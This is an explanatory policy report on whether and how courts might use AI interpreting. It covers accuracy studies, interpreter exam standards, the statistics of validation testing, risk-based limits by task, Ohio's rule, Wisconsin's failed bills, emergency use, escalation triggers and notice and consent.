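WHO's interpreters tested Wordly, an AI interpreting system, after colleagues asked whether such tools could keep meetings multilingual when funds were short. Their undated report refers to guidance from 2025, and the American Translators Association discussed its findings in June 2025. The interpreters chose 18 speeches from the May 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of six languages, and had Wordly interpret each into the other five, producing 90 renditions. The speeches averaged under three minutes but were deliberately difficult, with regional accents, figures, acronyms and fast delivery. Graders scored the content of each one- or two-sentence segment as 1, 0.5 or 0.

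The average score was 46%, and only one of the 90 renditions, the Australian speech in French, reached the pass mark of 75%. WHO also counted a single "reputational risk" as a fail, such as an error that ridiculed a speaker or could cause a diplomatic incident. All 90 renditions contained at least one, so none passed. WHO concluded that AI interpreting was not fit for meetings with outside participants, and allowed it only in internal staff meetings, preferably with someone present who understood the languages.

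The result is strong evidence against one product as it was when tested. WHO's interpreters had an interest in the outcome, although they published their criteria and the score for every rendition. They mention that another international organisation had tested a second product, KUDO, with very similar results. The software WHO tested is now at least a year and a half old, and WHO noted the progress of the previous two years and called its study a baseline for later comparisons, so it would be a mistake to quote "one in 90" as the pass rate of current systems.

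The 2026 results are better but uneven. The five systems Ding tested ranged from clearly competitive to clearly unusable. Two of them did worse than all 26 interpreters on the prepared speech, and the same two came last again on the interview. AI interpreting therefore has no single level of accuracy, and a court can't rely on a good result for a different product.

Braun and Singureanu's results from April 2026 are the most relevant to courts because they come from legal speech. Their accuracy score is 100 minus the weighted error points per 100 words. The software scored 93.6% for simultaneous interpreting from English, 91.1% for consecutive interpreting from English and 87.6% for consecutive interpreting into English. The results cover only one language pair and one customised system, tested on a script of about 35 minutes.

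None of these studies covers Haitian Creole, Uzbek or the other languages for which courts have the greatest shortage of interpreters. Romanian has far fewer speakers than Spanish, but it is an official language of the European Union and has plenty of translated text. Results for such languages may not hold for languages with much less translated text.

Orange County Superior Court in California has the most detailed figures from an American court, but they cover written translation rather than speech. Runyon's *AI in court translation* describes how the court adapted a Microsoft translation tool, trained it on court terminology and had certified translators review and score each output. The court started with lower-risk material, such as educational documents and video scripts.

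| Language | Usable as it stood | Needed minor corrections | Contained major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 57% | 39% | 4% |

In the first column, the software did far better in Spanish, which the court attributed to the larger supply of Spanish training material. In the last column, the two languages were almost equal. A court that chose languages by the share of usable output would reach a different conclusion from one that looked only at major errors, so the choice of measure matters as much as the pass mark.

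The figures can't be applied to a hearing. A written translation involves no accents, interruptions or mishearing, and in Orange County a certified translator could correct the errors before anyone relied on the text. Speech would probably have produced more errors and left less time to fix them. Courts can still copy the procedure: reporting results separately for each language, using certified reviewers and, as the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* recommends, starting small and continuing to assess the system. Even for text, results vary with the material. Biel cites an evaluation of the European Commission's translation tool in the EU's official languages, which found that how well the tool handled legal terms differed widely between language pairs and types of legal document.

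### How accurate human interpreters are

Supporters of AI interpreting can fairly object that human interpreters make mistakes too, and that the official standard for them is an exam score well below 100%. National Center for State Courts (2015) recommended that states set a pass mark of 70%. The current rules in Delaware Courts' *Court Interpreter Program* and Oregon Judicial Department's *OJD’s Oregon Certified Court Interpreter Program* set about the same pass mark, while the federal courts require 80%.

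| Oral examination | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Federal courts | 80%, as a single overall grade |
| Delaware Courts | 70% overall and on each of four sections |
| Oregon, certified | 70% overall, 70% in consecutive and simultaneous, at least 65% on each sight translation |
| Oregon, master level | 80% overall, 80% in consecutive and simultaneous, at least 75% on each sight translation |

Examiners fill the script with difficulties, so a 70% pass mark doesn't mean that a certified interpreter gets 30% of ordinary testimony wrong. Oregon's simultaneous passage has 75 scoring units in 800 to 850 words, or about one every 11 words. The Oregon Judicial Department reports that only about 18% of candidates there passed the oral examination over a 15-year period. Percentages from different examinations aren't interchangeable. The federal examination includes speech at up to 160 words a minute, compared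 with 120 in Oregon, and has three raters for each section.

Direct measurements of human error give a better comparison. Braun and Singureanu compare their software's scores of 87.6% to 93.6% with scores of 97.9% to 98.2% for professional conference interpreters, which means the software made roughly three to seven times as many weighted errors. This ratio is only a rough guide because the human scores come from a different study, in which interpreters worked remotely with fast, dense speech. Braun and Singureanu's team also plans controlled simulations with human interpreters, which should allow a fairer comparison.

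Ding's interpreters worked on the same recordings as the software. In the two halves of the interview, the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1 on the weighted error score, and advanced students averaged 11.8 and 15.7. The best system in each half scored 14.4, which was clearly worse than the average professional in both halves but slightly better than the average student in the second.

Courtroom interpreters would probably do better than those in Ding's study, who learned the topic only on arrival and couldn't ask a recorded speaker to repeat anything. But the study shows that software shouldn't be measured against an error-free human. In Korybski and colleagues' lecture test, human interpreters also made errors, though on most spontaneous speech good professionals made far fewer than the software.

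### The same bar or a different one

The simplest policy would require a machine to pass the examination that interpreters take, a standard courts already accept when a person's liberty is at stake. But full examinations exist in only some languages. Pennsylvania Courts' *Oral Proficiency Examination* lists full oral examinations in 17 languages, including Spanish, Mandarin, Ilocano and Somali. Uzbek and Bulgarian, two of the languages in which Ohio is short of interpreters, are not among them. According to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination*, the federal examination exists only in Spanish. For languages without an examination, a court would have to create a test before it could hold a machine to any standard.

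The weakness of this policy is that an examination score is better evidence of a person's reliability in court than of a machine's. An interpreter who misses a word can ask the witness to repeat it, while software with the same score may mistranslate it without any sign of doubt. Software errors can also affect more cases. If one version systematically mistranslates a bail term, it does so in every courtroom that uses it, whereas an interpreter's bad habit affects only that interpreter's cases.

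These differences support a higher standard for machines, but such a standard could leave people without any interpreting. When the alternative is an untested bilingual volunteer or another month in jail waiting for an interpreter, a system somewhat below professional standard may still be an improvement. Braun and Singureanu leave open whether evaluation should take into account the available alternatives and the risk of the setting. The lack of alternatives is a good reason to vary where a court uses a system according to its results, but it does not make the system accurate.

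A pass mark that counts only critical errors, such as reversed negations, wrong numbers and wrong people, comes closest to measuring the harm that matters. It would ignore awkward phrasing. But many small changes in tone or certainty can together harm a witness, even if none is critical alone. Raters would also have to agree on which errors are critical, preferably with a lawyer's help, because an interpreter may not know that one date decides whether a claim is too late.

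A sensible standard therefore requires the system to reach at least the interpreters' pass mark on scoring units, separately in each direction and mode, so that good results on judges' speeches can't make up for poor results on witnesses' answers. The system should also stay below a fixed rate of critical errors over the whole test. Ideally, some qualified interpreters would take the same test, with raters who don't know which renditions are human. The court could then compare the system's error rate with a measured human rate instead of an assumed one.

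WHO's rule that one serious error fails a rendition resembles a strict version of the second part, but how strict it is depends on the length of the test. Suppose a system makes a critical error in 1 of every 1,000 utterances. It would have about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 utterances, but only about a 5% chance of passing one of 3,000. A "no critical errors" rule is therefore of little use unless it also sets the number of utterances tested.

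### How many utterances a test needs

Suppose the system makes a critical error in a proportion *p* of utterances, and the errors are independent. The probability of finding none in *n* utterances is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could plausibly be after a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of *n* utterances finds no critical errors, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of critical errors is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no critical errors would happen less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A test of 100 utterances with no critical errors shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the court needs about 3,000 utterances with no critical errors.

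The court needs 3,000 test utterances for each language in each direction. Testing Spanish into English and English into Spanish takes 6,000 utterances, and testing five languages in both directions takes 30,000. If raters find one critical error in 3,000 utterances, the upper bound on the critical error rate rises to about 1.6 per 1,000. The court would need a sample of about 4,700 utterances with only one error to bring the bound back to 1 per 1,000.

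Even at a rate of exactly 1 critical error in 1,000 utterances, a system would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰) of making at least one critical error in a hearing of 400 utterances. To reduce this to one hearing in twenty, the rate would have to be about 1 in 7,800, and demonstrating that rate would require a test of more than 23,000 utterances with no critical errors.

The calculation also assumes that utterances are independent, but those from the same person are not. A recogniser that makes many errors with one witness's accent will probably do so all day. Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of utterances per speaker and ρ measures how much a speaker's errors cluster together. With 100 utterances per speaker and a modest ρ of 0.02, the court would need about three times as many utterances, or 9,000. With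 only 10 per speaker, it would need about 3,500. Recording many speakers briefly therefore requires far fewer utterances than recording a few at length, and it covers more accents.

No existing test, including those for human interpreters, comes close to these numbers. The consecutive and simultaneous parts of Oregon's examination have 165 scoring units in total. By the same formula, a perfect score would show an error rate below about 1.8%. Courts accept this from people partly because interpreters can correct themselves, and partly because nobody has asked for more. The larger test is easier to justify for software because a product's result could apply to thousands of hearings, while a person's result applies to one interpreter.

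Testing is still expensive. If a rater needs one minute per utterance, two raters checking 3,000 utterances in each direction will spend 200 hours between them on a single language. Few county courts could afford this, but states could share the work, as they already share interpreter examinations. For rare languages, money may not be enough, because the test requires several qualified bilingual raters and the court is considering AI because it can't find even one interpreter. If nobody can check the output, the court has no test results to justify allowing the system for that language.

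### Testing again after an update

A validation result applies only to the version tested. Ding warns that later updates to any of the five systems could change its standing, and an update won't necessarily be an improvement. Even one that raises average quality may introduce new mistakes in one dialect. If an update corrects 30 test utterances and spoils five others, the average goes up, but in one of those five the new version may reverse a negation that the old version interpreted correctly.

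To find such changes, the court can keep its test recordings and play them to the new version. This is easier than retesting a person, because software can repeat the same test under the same conditions. A program can pick out the renditions that differ from the previous version, so raters need to check only those, listening to the audio if the synthetic voice has changed. A sudden fall in automatic scores for one language or accent shows where to look first. At the start, the court should also run the same version more than once to measure how much its output varies between runs. Ding's study doesn't show this variation, because it ran each system only once on each text.

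If a court reuses its test recordings, an online system may do well on them without doing better in court, because the vendor receives the recordings each time and could use them to train later versions. Examiners face a similar problem with human candidates. Under the National Center for State Courts' rules, candidates who retake an exam get a different version and must wait at least six months before seeing the same one again. A court can forbid the vendor to keep or train on its recordings, and can replace some of them at each retest. If the system does much better on the old recordings than on comparable new ones, it has probably been trained on the old ones.

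The court can retest a system after a change only if it knows about the change, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and to keep the approved version running until the new one has passed. A new synthetic voice may need only a listening check, but a new speech recogniser, a new translation model or a move to a speech-to-speech design needs the full test. So does a major change in the court's own setup or use, such as new microphones or a different type of hearing. Between updates, the court can audit recordings of real hearings to check whether the test predicted the errors that occur in practice.

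## Which proceedings and tasks AI may interpret

Testing can show how often a system makes critical errors, but the harm from an error depends on where it happens. A misinterpreted guilty plea may lead to years in prison, whereas misinterpreted directions within the courthouse waste only a few minutes. A limit on use therefore has to match the system's test results to particular proceedings, stages, tasks and languages.

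Limits on when AI may interpret would resemble rules courts already have for human interpreters. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Superintendence Restructuring Reference Chart* lists one standard for when an interpreter may appear by video and another for when an interpreter should not, with a similar pair for the telephone. CEPEJ makes a similar distinction for Easy Language, a simplified way of speaking meant mainly for people with cognitive disabilities. It considers Easy Language more suitable for explaining procedural steps and rights than for questioning witnesses or announcing binding decisions, because simplifying speech can make it less precise.

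### Six criteria

The stakes are what a person could lose if the rendition is wrong. Bruno Romero, who manages language services for Ohio's Supreme Court, told WYSO that a defendant might think the charge is stealing a toolbox when the device says it is stealing a dump truck. The stakes aren't always obvious from the subject. A hearing date is easy to say, but Spulak points out that someone given the wrong date may miss the hearing and then face arrest or lose the case by default.

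It also matters whether the speech is evidence. A witness's exact words, hesitations and ambiguities can decide a case, whereas a visitor asking where the cafeteria is needs only the gist of the answer. CEPEJ asks courts to take particular care in arranging technology-supported interpreting for hearings that involve complex evidence, sensitive questioning or an assessment of credibility.

Interactive speech is harder to interpret than a prepared announcement. CEPEJ urges particular caution with AI in spoken exchanges, where meaning may depend on context, culture or the speaker's intent. Interaction also makes conversations longer, so the software has more chances to fail. Suppose a system makes a critical error in 1 of every 200 utterances, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one critical error is about 2% in an exchange of 4 utterances at an information desk, 18% in a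 routine hearing of 40 utterances, and 87% in 400 utterances of testimony.

Some interpreting errors are easier to notice and undo than others. A visitor who ends up on the wrong floor finds out within minutes and can ask again. A defendant who has pleaded guilty to the wrong thing needs a lawyer, a motion and a judge who accepts that the interpreting failed, and nobody can give back time already spent in custody. A court also can't undo an error until somebody discovers it, and a witness whose answer was interpreted as something plausible but false may never know.

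The fifth criterion is the language. Spulak cites a 2021 study of emergency department discharge instructions, which found that Google Translate was 94% accurate in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 83% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 68% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. The study tested old software on written text, and current systems should do better. But the gap between the best and worst languages was so wide that a court should list the permitted languages instead of approving a product for all of them.

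Finally, the court has to ask whether it can get a qualified interpreter before the delay does harm. Harm may begin after a few hours for someone in a cell, or after a month for someone changing a name. The search should also include interpreters who can appear by video from another state or country.

The table applies four of the criteria to common tasks. It leaves out the language and the supply of interpreters because they vary from case to case. No court has adopted everything in the last column.

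| Task | Stakes | Evidence? | Interaction | Can the court undo an error? | Reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions and opening hours | A few lost minutes | No | One question | Yes, at once | AI, or a sign that a human translated |
| Scheduling | A missed hearing, arrest or default | No | Short | Often, but only after harm | AI for the conversation, with the date confirmed in a notice that a human translated |
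| Clerk's counter | A missed deadline or the wrong form | Rarely | Open-ended | Sometimes | AI only to find out what the person needs |
| Uncontested routine hearing | An objection nobody hears, or a misunderstood order | Rarely | Usually short | Usually, with a new hearing | Qualified interpreter, by video if necessary |
| Bail or release hearing | Custody, or a breach of conditions | Sometimes | Moderate | Not the days in custody | Qualified interpreter, with AI at most as an emergency measure |
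| Plea | A conviction and the loss of trial rights | Yes, an admission | Scripted questions with free answers | Only by a formal challenge | Qualified interpreter |
| Testimony | A false finding of fact | Yes | High | Rarely, without a recording of the original | Qualified interpreter |
| Sentencing | A breach of misunderstood conditions, or a missed appeal | Sometimes | Mostly one-way | In part | Qualified interpreter |
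| Lawyer–client talk | Bad decisions and lost confidentiality | No | High | Rarely, because nobody else hears it | Qualified interpreter |

A court can split some tasks, such as scheduling, between AI and text translated by a human. Software can help a clerk and a visitor agree on a date. The court can then write the date in numbers on a reusable form that a human has translated, so that no one comes to court on the wrong day because of a misheard "Tuesday". The same approach works for directions, opening hours and most other predictable messages, so the tasks that suit AI best are often ones a court could handle with printed cards.

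Uncontested hearings are harder to classify because nobody can be sure a hearing is uncontested until it ends. A judge may expect only to set a new date, but the defendant may then try to say that he wants a different lawyer or hasn't received his medication in jail. If the software omits or weakens that remark, the hearing continues as uncontested because nobody understood the objection. A court that wants to use AI in these hearings would do better to start with purely administrative messages, such as "your hearing will start at two o'clock", and bring in a human interpreter as soon as the defendant has something to say.

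Using software to interpret sentencing is risky, even though the judge does most of the talking and often works from standard wording. The defendant leaves with conditions to obey, and an error in interpreting one of them could lead to a breach and then to jail. In Government Technology's *Bill Would Allow AI-Assisted Translation in Wis. Courtrooms*, Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues that the people who run the justice system owe a defendant a justification for the sentence, given on an individual, human level. This is a separate objection that a more accurate system wouldn't answer, though one can reply that the judge still gives the reasons, whoever or whatever interprets them.

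Conversations between lawyers and clients belong among the most strictly limited uses in the table, even though they aren't evidence. No judge is present to notice confusion, and there is normally no record to check. Clients may decide whether to plead guilty based on these conversations. Confidentiality is also a problem because, as Spulak notes, providers of free translation software may use what people enter to train their systems.

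### What the NCSC and Ohio allow

In a guide for the NCSC, Spulak says courts should use only qualified interpreters in the courtroom and never machine translation, which in the guide includes AI interpreting. Outside the courtroom, courts should still use qualified interpreters or bilingual staff whenever possible. Machine translation is acceptable there only for brief, simple exchanges that convey limited information with no legal content.

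The guide gives three examples of acceptable use of AI interpreting. Staff may use it to give directions to places such as the bathroom or the self-help centre. Spulak advises more care with "Where is a particular courtroom?" and "Where can I file court paperwork?", because a wrong answer could have legal consequences. Staff may also use it to collect the information needed to refer someone to a legal aid office or another service, provided this isn't the only way to get a referral. Finally, they may use it to take a first, broad look at a person's situation and work out what language services they need.

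The third example is hard to distinguish from what the guide forbids. Spulak reserves extended or nuanced conversations about "an individual's situation" for humans, yet accepts software for preliminary questions about the same subject. The difference seems to be the purpose. A clerk may use software to learn that a woman speaks Mixtec and has come about a protection order, and then find her an interpreter, but shouldn't use it to ask what her husband did. In practice she may start telling the story anyway, so the limit only works if staff know when to stop using the software.

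A rule that bars AI interpreting inside the courtroom but allows it outside is easy to apply, but it doesn't match the risk very closely. It would bar AI from interpreting a judge's announcement of a lunch break but allow it to interpret a lawyer's explanation of a plea offer in the corridor. The NCSC addresses this with a second rule, which bars machine translation of legal or procedural information anywhere.

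Ohio's rule uses different terms. *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations* (Heisig, 2025) quotes the adopted version, which bars court officials from using AI to interpret "any substantive legal proceeding, case, or court function", whether people listen to the output or read it as captions. Covering captions closes a loophole, because a vendor could otherwise describe translated subtitles as a reading aid instead of interpreting. The key phrases match the draft that the court published for comment earlier in the year.

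The rule is more lenient about written translation. Courts may use AI to translate general information that doesn't affect anyone's rights, such as websites, signs, chatbots and opening hours, if they disclose the use of AI and warn that the text may contain errors. A qualified translator or native speaker should review this material "when possible", so a court without either can publish it unreviewed. Courts may not use AI to translate "substantive legal writings", such as forms, orders and lists of probation conditions.

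A chatbot is harder to place on this list than a sign with fixed wording, because people can ask it anything, including whether an eviction notice is valid. The chatbot has to decline such questions or pass the person to a human. Otherwise a tool that Ohio permits for general information will give out the kind of legal information the rule is meant to protect.

The ban on AI interpreting also doesn't clearly cover a conversation at the clerk's counter or with a probation officer. The Supreme Court of Ohio's draft defines a "case or court function" as any hearing, trial, conference or other appearance before a judge, magistrate or other court official. It puts clerks' counters, self-help centres, probation services and custody evaluations in a separate category, ancillary court services. The permission to use AI applies only to writing, so it doesn't cover these conversations. According to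 Court News Ohio, a separate rule on ancillary services, formerly Rule 89 and now Rule 9.11, sets standards for providing language services there and covers the use of qualified court staff.

An Ohio court can't have software translate a written list of probation conditions, but because of this gap, the AI rule may let a probation officer discuss the same conditions through a telephone app. Both uses would get the same result under the six criteria, since misunderstanding a curfew can send someone to jail in either case.

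### Risk categories elsewhere

Courts outside Ohio can't simply adopt a ready-made list of high-risk proceedings. The SAFE-AI Task Force's toolkit, for example, leaves each organisation to define low and high risk. The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a high-risk category, but court interpreting doesn't fit neatly into it.

Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. "Interpret" here means working out what the facts and the law mean, not translating between languages. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, say the category shouldn't cover purely ancillary administrative activities. They also give the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may fall outside the high-risk rules.

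None of this mentions software that interprets for a witness. One could argue that such software helps a judge establish the facts, because the judge has only its translation to rely on. The argument is much stronger for testimony than for booking an appointment. But the classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and the provider of a general translation product would probably say it never meant the product for finding facts. A court that wants the protections of the high-risk category, such as logging and human oversight, would be safer writing them into its contract.

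The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 at the latest, so courts and vendors should check which date is in force.

### Wisconsin's bills

In contrast to Ohio's approach, Wisconsin legislators proposed almost no limit. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 292* (2025) would have let a court allow AI "in lieu of or in addition to an interpreter" in any civil or criminal proceeding, and municipal courts and state agencies could have done the same. The judge would not have needed the waiver that the law otherwise requires when a person goes without an interpreter. The bill is less than two pages long and doesn't mention accuracy, testing, languages, monitoring or records.

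A second bill, the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 377*, went further. It would have made English the state's official language and let any state or local body offer AI tools wherever the law requires it to appoint an interpreter. Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting* reports that a committee member at an October 2025 hearing noted that the definition of "state agency" was broad enough to include the university hospital and schools across the state.

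The sponsors of Wisconsin's AB 377 first pointed to the cost of interpreters. The state's county courts spent more than $3.7 million on interpreters in 2023, and counties pay most of the cost. Dane County's spending rose from about $171,000 in 2014 to more than $408,000 in 2024, when it hired over 90 interpreters, according to Government Technology. Waukesha County's spending rose from $50,000 to more than $182,000 over the same period. Representative David Murphy, the bill's lead sponsor, said courts sometimes fly interpreters in from other states because they can't find anyone qualified nearby.

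Delay was another argument for Wisconsin's AB 292. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that judges in the state have had to postpone cases while they looked for an interpreter, especially in less common languages. Senator Chris Kapenga, who co-wrote the bill, saw it as the first step towards a pilot programme in which courts would try different products and learn which ones to trust. Courts that preferred human interpreters could have kept them.

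There was little experience of live use to support AB 292. A newspaper headline in May 2025 suggested that the bill could make Wisconsin the first state to use AI as a courtroom interpreter. The only state that had told the NCSC it used such software used it just for English captions, without translation. A pilot would have produced useful evidence, but the bill didn't require one. Every Wisconsin court could have started using any product on the day the law took effect.

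Representative Dave Maxey, AB 292's other author, said that people could look at the screen and know that it had translated what they said. This would help catch speech recognition errors. A Spanish speaker who said "sesenta" could see "setenta" in the Spanish transcript and object. But that speaker can't check the English translation without knowing English, and someone who reads poorly can't check either text.

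Opponents argued mainly from due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court has held that a criminal defendant who doesn't understand English has a constitutional right to have the trial translated, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Wisconsin told legislators in 2025. The ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB 292/SB 295* (2025) also lists civil cases that the bill would have covered, including the termination of parental rights, detention in a mental health facility and orders to take medication against a person's will.

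Amanda Merkwae of the ACLU of Wisconsin cited examples from the Stanford Legal Design Lab in which AI translated "trial" as "test" and "due date" as the date a baby is due, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026). She asked whether the developer, the vendor, the court or the state would be responsible if an error affected a trial, which AB 377 did not specify. The State Bar of Wisconsin and Disability Rights Wisconsin also registered against the bill. Deaf witnesses told legislators that AI wasn't ready to translate American Sign Language, which uses movement and facial expression.

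The bill's lack of standards is a more lasting problem than examples of bad translations, which vendors can fix and which quickly improving software may not repeat. Even if one product became as accurate as a certified interpreter, the bill would have let a court choose a less accurate one, or use the accurate one in a language in which nobody had tested it. Zimmermann pointed out that letting counties decline to use AI, the sponsors' main reassurance, protects nobody in a county that does use it. Spulak's guide likewise recommends one policy for a whole jurisdiction.

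The savings are also uncertain. The American Translators Association (2025) predicted that mistrials, overturned convictions and appeals would raise costs and lengthen waits, but it gave no estimate. AI saves the most money when nobody checks it, and the savings shrink once a court adds proper safeguards. If a qualified interpreter has to monitor every hearing, the court still pays for the interpreter.

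Republicans amended AB 377 to exclude cases in which someone is accused of a violent crime. The amendment did limit use, but the charge is a poor indicator of risk. The exclusion would have barred AI from telling a robbery defendant when to return after a recess, yet allowed it in a hearing to end a mother's parental rights, because nobody in that hearing is accused of a crime. A limit based on the stage and the task, such as one covering pleas, testimony and any decision about liberty or custody of a child, would have matched the opponents' concerns much more closely.

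The Assembly passed AB 377 by 51 votes to 45 on 15 January 2026, and a Senate committee recommended it by 3 votes to 2 in March. It failed in the Senate on 23 March, according to LegiScan's *WI AB377*. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 295* (2025), the companion to AB 292, failed the same day, and AB 292 never reached a floor vote. One Republican, Jessie Rodriguez, had voted with the Democrats against AB 377. Rodriguez accepted that there was a shortage but doubted that the software would give the parties accurate information.

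### When the court can't find an interpreter

The best argument for wider use is that AI is better than no interpreter at all. Someone who would otherwise wait weeks in jail for an Uzbek interpreter might reasonably prefer an imperfect machine today. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Government Technology, "If the alternative is not having a translator, it's clearly an improvement." But he was worried about using AI to replace existing interpreters, partly because judges might think it more reliable than it is.

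Whether the argument holds in a given case depends on whether the court could find a human interpreter. CEPEJ's Guideline 4 lists options for a court that finds no qualified interpreter within a reasonable time. It can use an interpreter by video, appoint one from another country, look outside the official register, or ask universities and specialist networks. As a last resort, it can use relay interpreting through a third language. In one CEPEJ example, a court in Vienna can't find a Somali interpreter in Austria, so it appoints an authorised court interpreter in Berlin, who works remotely.

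CEPEJ also describes an urgent hearing in Tigré, a language of the Horn of Africa, for which there is no qualified interpreter, even in other countries. The judge appoints a bilingual member of the community. The court checks that this person is independent, explains the limits of the role, slows the questioning and breaks it into short segments, records the hearing on video where the law allows, and notes all of this in the case file.

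CEPEJ's list of measures doesn't include AI, but the list is only illustrative, so the guideline doesn't rule AI out. A separate guideline on automated systems allows their use with human oversight. Still, it would be strange for a court to use AI before telephoning Berlin for a human interpreter.

Wisconsin law allowed interpreters to work by telephone or video in many proceedings but not in criminal trials, although other states had long permitted it, according to Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation* (2025). A bill to allow remote human interpreters at trials, if the parties agreed, passed the Senate but never got a vote in the Assembly. The restriction therefore contributed to Wisconsin's interpreter shortage, and lifting it would have required no new technology.

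Ohio bars AI interpreting, but to enlarge its pool of human interpreters it lowered the minimum examination score for some substitutes from 65% to 55%. Romero told WYSO that this gives courts someone to use in a pinch, instead of somebody "from a language agency or the street" whose ability nobody knows. A person who scores 55% has missed almost half of the marked items. A good AI system might do better on the same script in Spanish or Mandarin, but Ohio has not compared the two.

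There are good reasons to treat them differently. The substitute interpreter can take an oath, ask a witness to repeat something and admit to not understanding, and a judge can question the person about their experience. These advantages don't prove that the person will be more accurate. If Ohio revisits its rule, it could give the interpreter and the software the same test and see which makes more critical errors. The software might do better in some widely spoken languages, but that would matter less because Ohio has less trouble finding interpreters for them.

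A court that can't find an interpreter for a rare language usually can't test AI software in that language either, which tends to undermine the case for using it. Heisig reports that Ohio had 275 interpreters in October 2025, with as few as one proficient person for some dialects. That person might do more good by checking the software's output for several courts than by travelling to one hearing at a time, but someone would still have to pay for the work.

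The argument is most persuasive for people in custody, because waiting itself seriously harms them. Even so, a court can use software for limited tasks during the three-week wait without having it interpret the whole case. On the first day, software can help identify the person's language and dialect, which speeds up the search for an interpreter. It can also explain that the hearing has moved and why. Spulak quotes similar advice about documents that a federal official gave on Digital.gov in 2022. Staff who urgently need the gist of a foreign-language text may use machine translation, but should then send the text to a competent translator.

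A court could extend this principle to urgent release hearings by letting AI interpret when no human interpreter is available that day, provided the hearing can only improve the person's position. The judge could order release but not longer detention, and the prosecution could not use anything the person said through the software as evidence. A qualified interpreter would go over the release conditions with the person by telephone within a few days, since a misunderstood curfew could put them back in jail. If the judge did not order release, the person would stay in custody and still have a full hearing later.

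This would make most errors repairable, but not all. A garbled answer might persuade a judge not to release someone who would have been freed if the answer had been interpreted accurately. Exceptions also tend to grow. Once a cheap emergency measure exists, a county has less reason to hire interpreters or keep searching for them, and Wisconsin's sponsors said openly that they wanted to save money. A court can resist this by documenting each search on the record, as Ohio's judges must before they use a substitute, and by publishing how often it uses the exception. If a court uses the exception routinely for Spanish, it has a hiring problem rather than an emergency.

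### When a simple exchange becomes a legal one

Spulak warns that exchanges can change from low to high risk, and recommends training staff to recognise the change. For example, a man at the clerk's counter might ask, through a translation app, where to hand in a paper. When the clerk asks what it is, he says it's about his apartment and asks whether he has to be out by Friday. A request for directions has become a question about whether and when he will lose his home.

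The clerk has to escalate at that point. The court should name the triggers, because a rule like "stop when it gets complicated" leaves too much to a busy clerk. Some triggers concern the subject, so the clerk should switch when the person mentions a deadline, a payment, a court order, a right, a danger, or anything that someone did or is accused of doing. In this example, the folded paper should already have been enough, since where to file something was one of Spulak's doubtful questions.

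Triggers based on the subject have a serious weakness, because the clerk learns the subject from the software. If the app turns "Is my trial today?" into "Is my test today?", the clerk hears nothing about a trial and may send the defendant to the community college across the street. Other triggers should therefore work without an accurate translation:

- the exchange goes beyond a fixed number of turns, say six;
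- either person repeats a question, or gets an answer that doesn't fit it;
- the person shows a court document or a case number;
- the person seems frightened, upset or confused;
- the language or dialect isn't one that the court has approved for the system;
- anyone asks for a human.

At a counter, either the clerk or the visitor should be able to trigger the switch to a human interpreter, and the clerk shouldn't need a supervisor's permission. If a court ever uses AI in a hearing, the parties, the lawyers and any interpreter present should also be able to stop its use. The judge then decides whether the hearing can continue, as judges already do when equipment fails. CEPEJ advises courts to pause when technical problems substantially impair interpreting, and to document what happened. Doubts should count in favour of switching, because a missed switch can lose someone their case, while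 an unnecessary one takes a few minutes and adds an interpreter's fee.

After a legal subject has come up in court, interpreting should return from a human to AI only once someone has explicitly decided that the subject is finished. Otherwise, an interpreter on an hourly rate may leave as soon as the conversation sounds simple again. The SAFE-AI Task Force recommends a way to move from AI to a human "or vice-versa" at any time, which may suit a business meeting but lacks this safeguard.

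The human interpreter should also start over rather than continue from the software's last sentence. The clerk can ask the man to explain again what his paper is and what he wants to know. This takes a minute or two and may reveal that the app got the question wrong from the start. Spulak applies a similar rule to referrals. Software may help someone reach a court service, but the service must then provide an interpreter.

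None of this works unless a human interpreter can take over. A counter that uses AI in five languages needs a telephone line to interpreters in all five during its opening hours, and staff should test the line before they need it. If nobody answers, the exchange has to stop. The clerk can then accept the man's paper and stamp it with that day's date so that the wait doesn't make him miss a deadline. The clerk can also give him a human-translated card with the time an interpreter will be there.

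## Notice, consent and the right to a human interpreter

Even where a court's rules allow AI interpreting, the person who depends on it may not want it. In a hypothetical case, a human interpreter is assisting Mr Ortega, a Spanish-speaking defendant, by video but has to leave for another case in fifteen minutes. The judge proposes that software interpret the last part of the hearing, in which everyone will agree on a new date, as the court's rules permit. Before switching the software on, the judge has to decide whether to tell Mr Ortega about it, ask for his agreement, or have him give up a right.

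### Notice, consent and waiver

Notice means telling people that software is interpreting or translating. Spulak reprints a sample notice for California court websites, with the warning that Google Translate "can result in mistakes and give you the wrong information". Readers don't have to respond to the notice. That may be enough for a page of opening hours, which they can check by telephone. Spulak thinks a notice should also tell people that they can always ask for a human interpreter or translator, but the sample omits this.

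Consent means that the person agrees to the use of the software and could have said no. Spulak recommends getting consent as well as giving notice whenever court staff use software to talk to someone in person. A sign on the clerk's counter saying "We use AI translation" gives notice, but a visitor who starts talking hasn't consented, because they may not have read the sign or known of any alternative.

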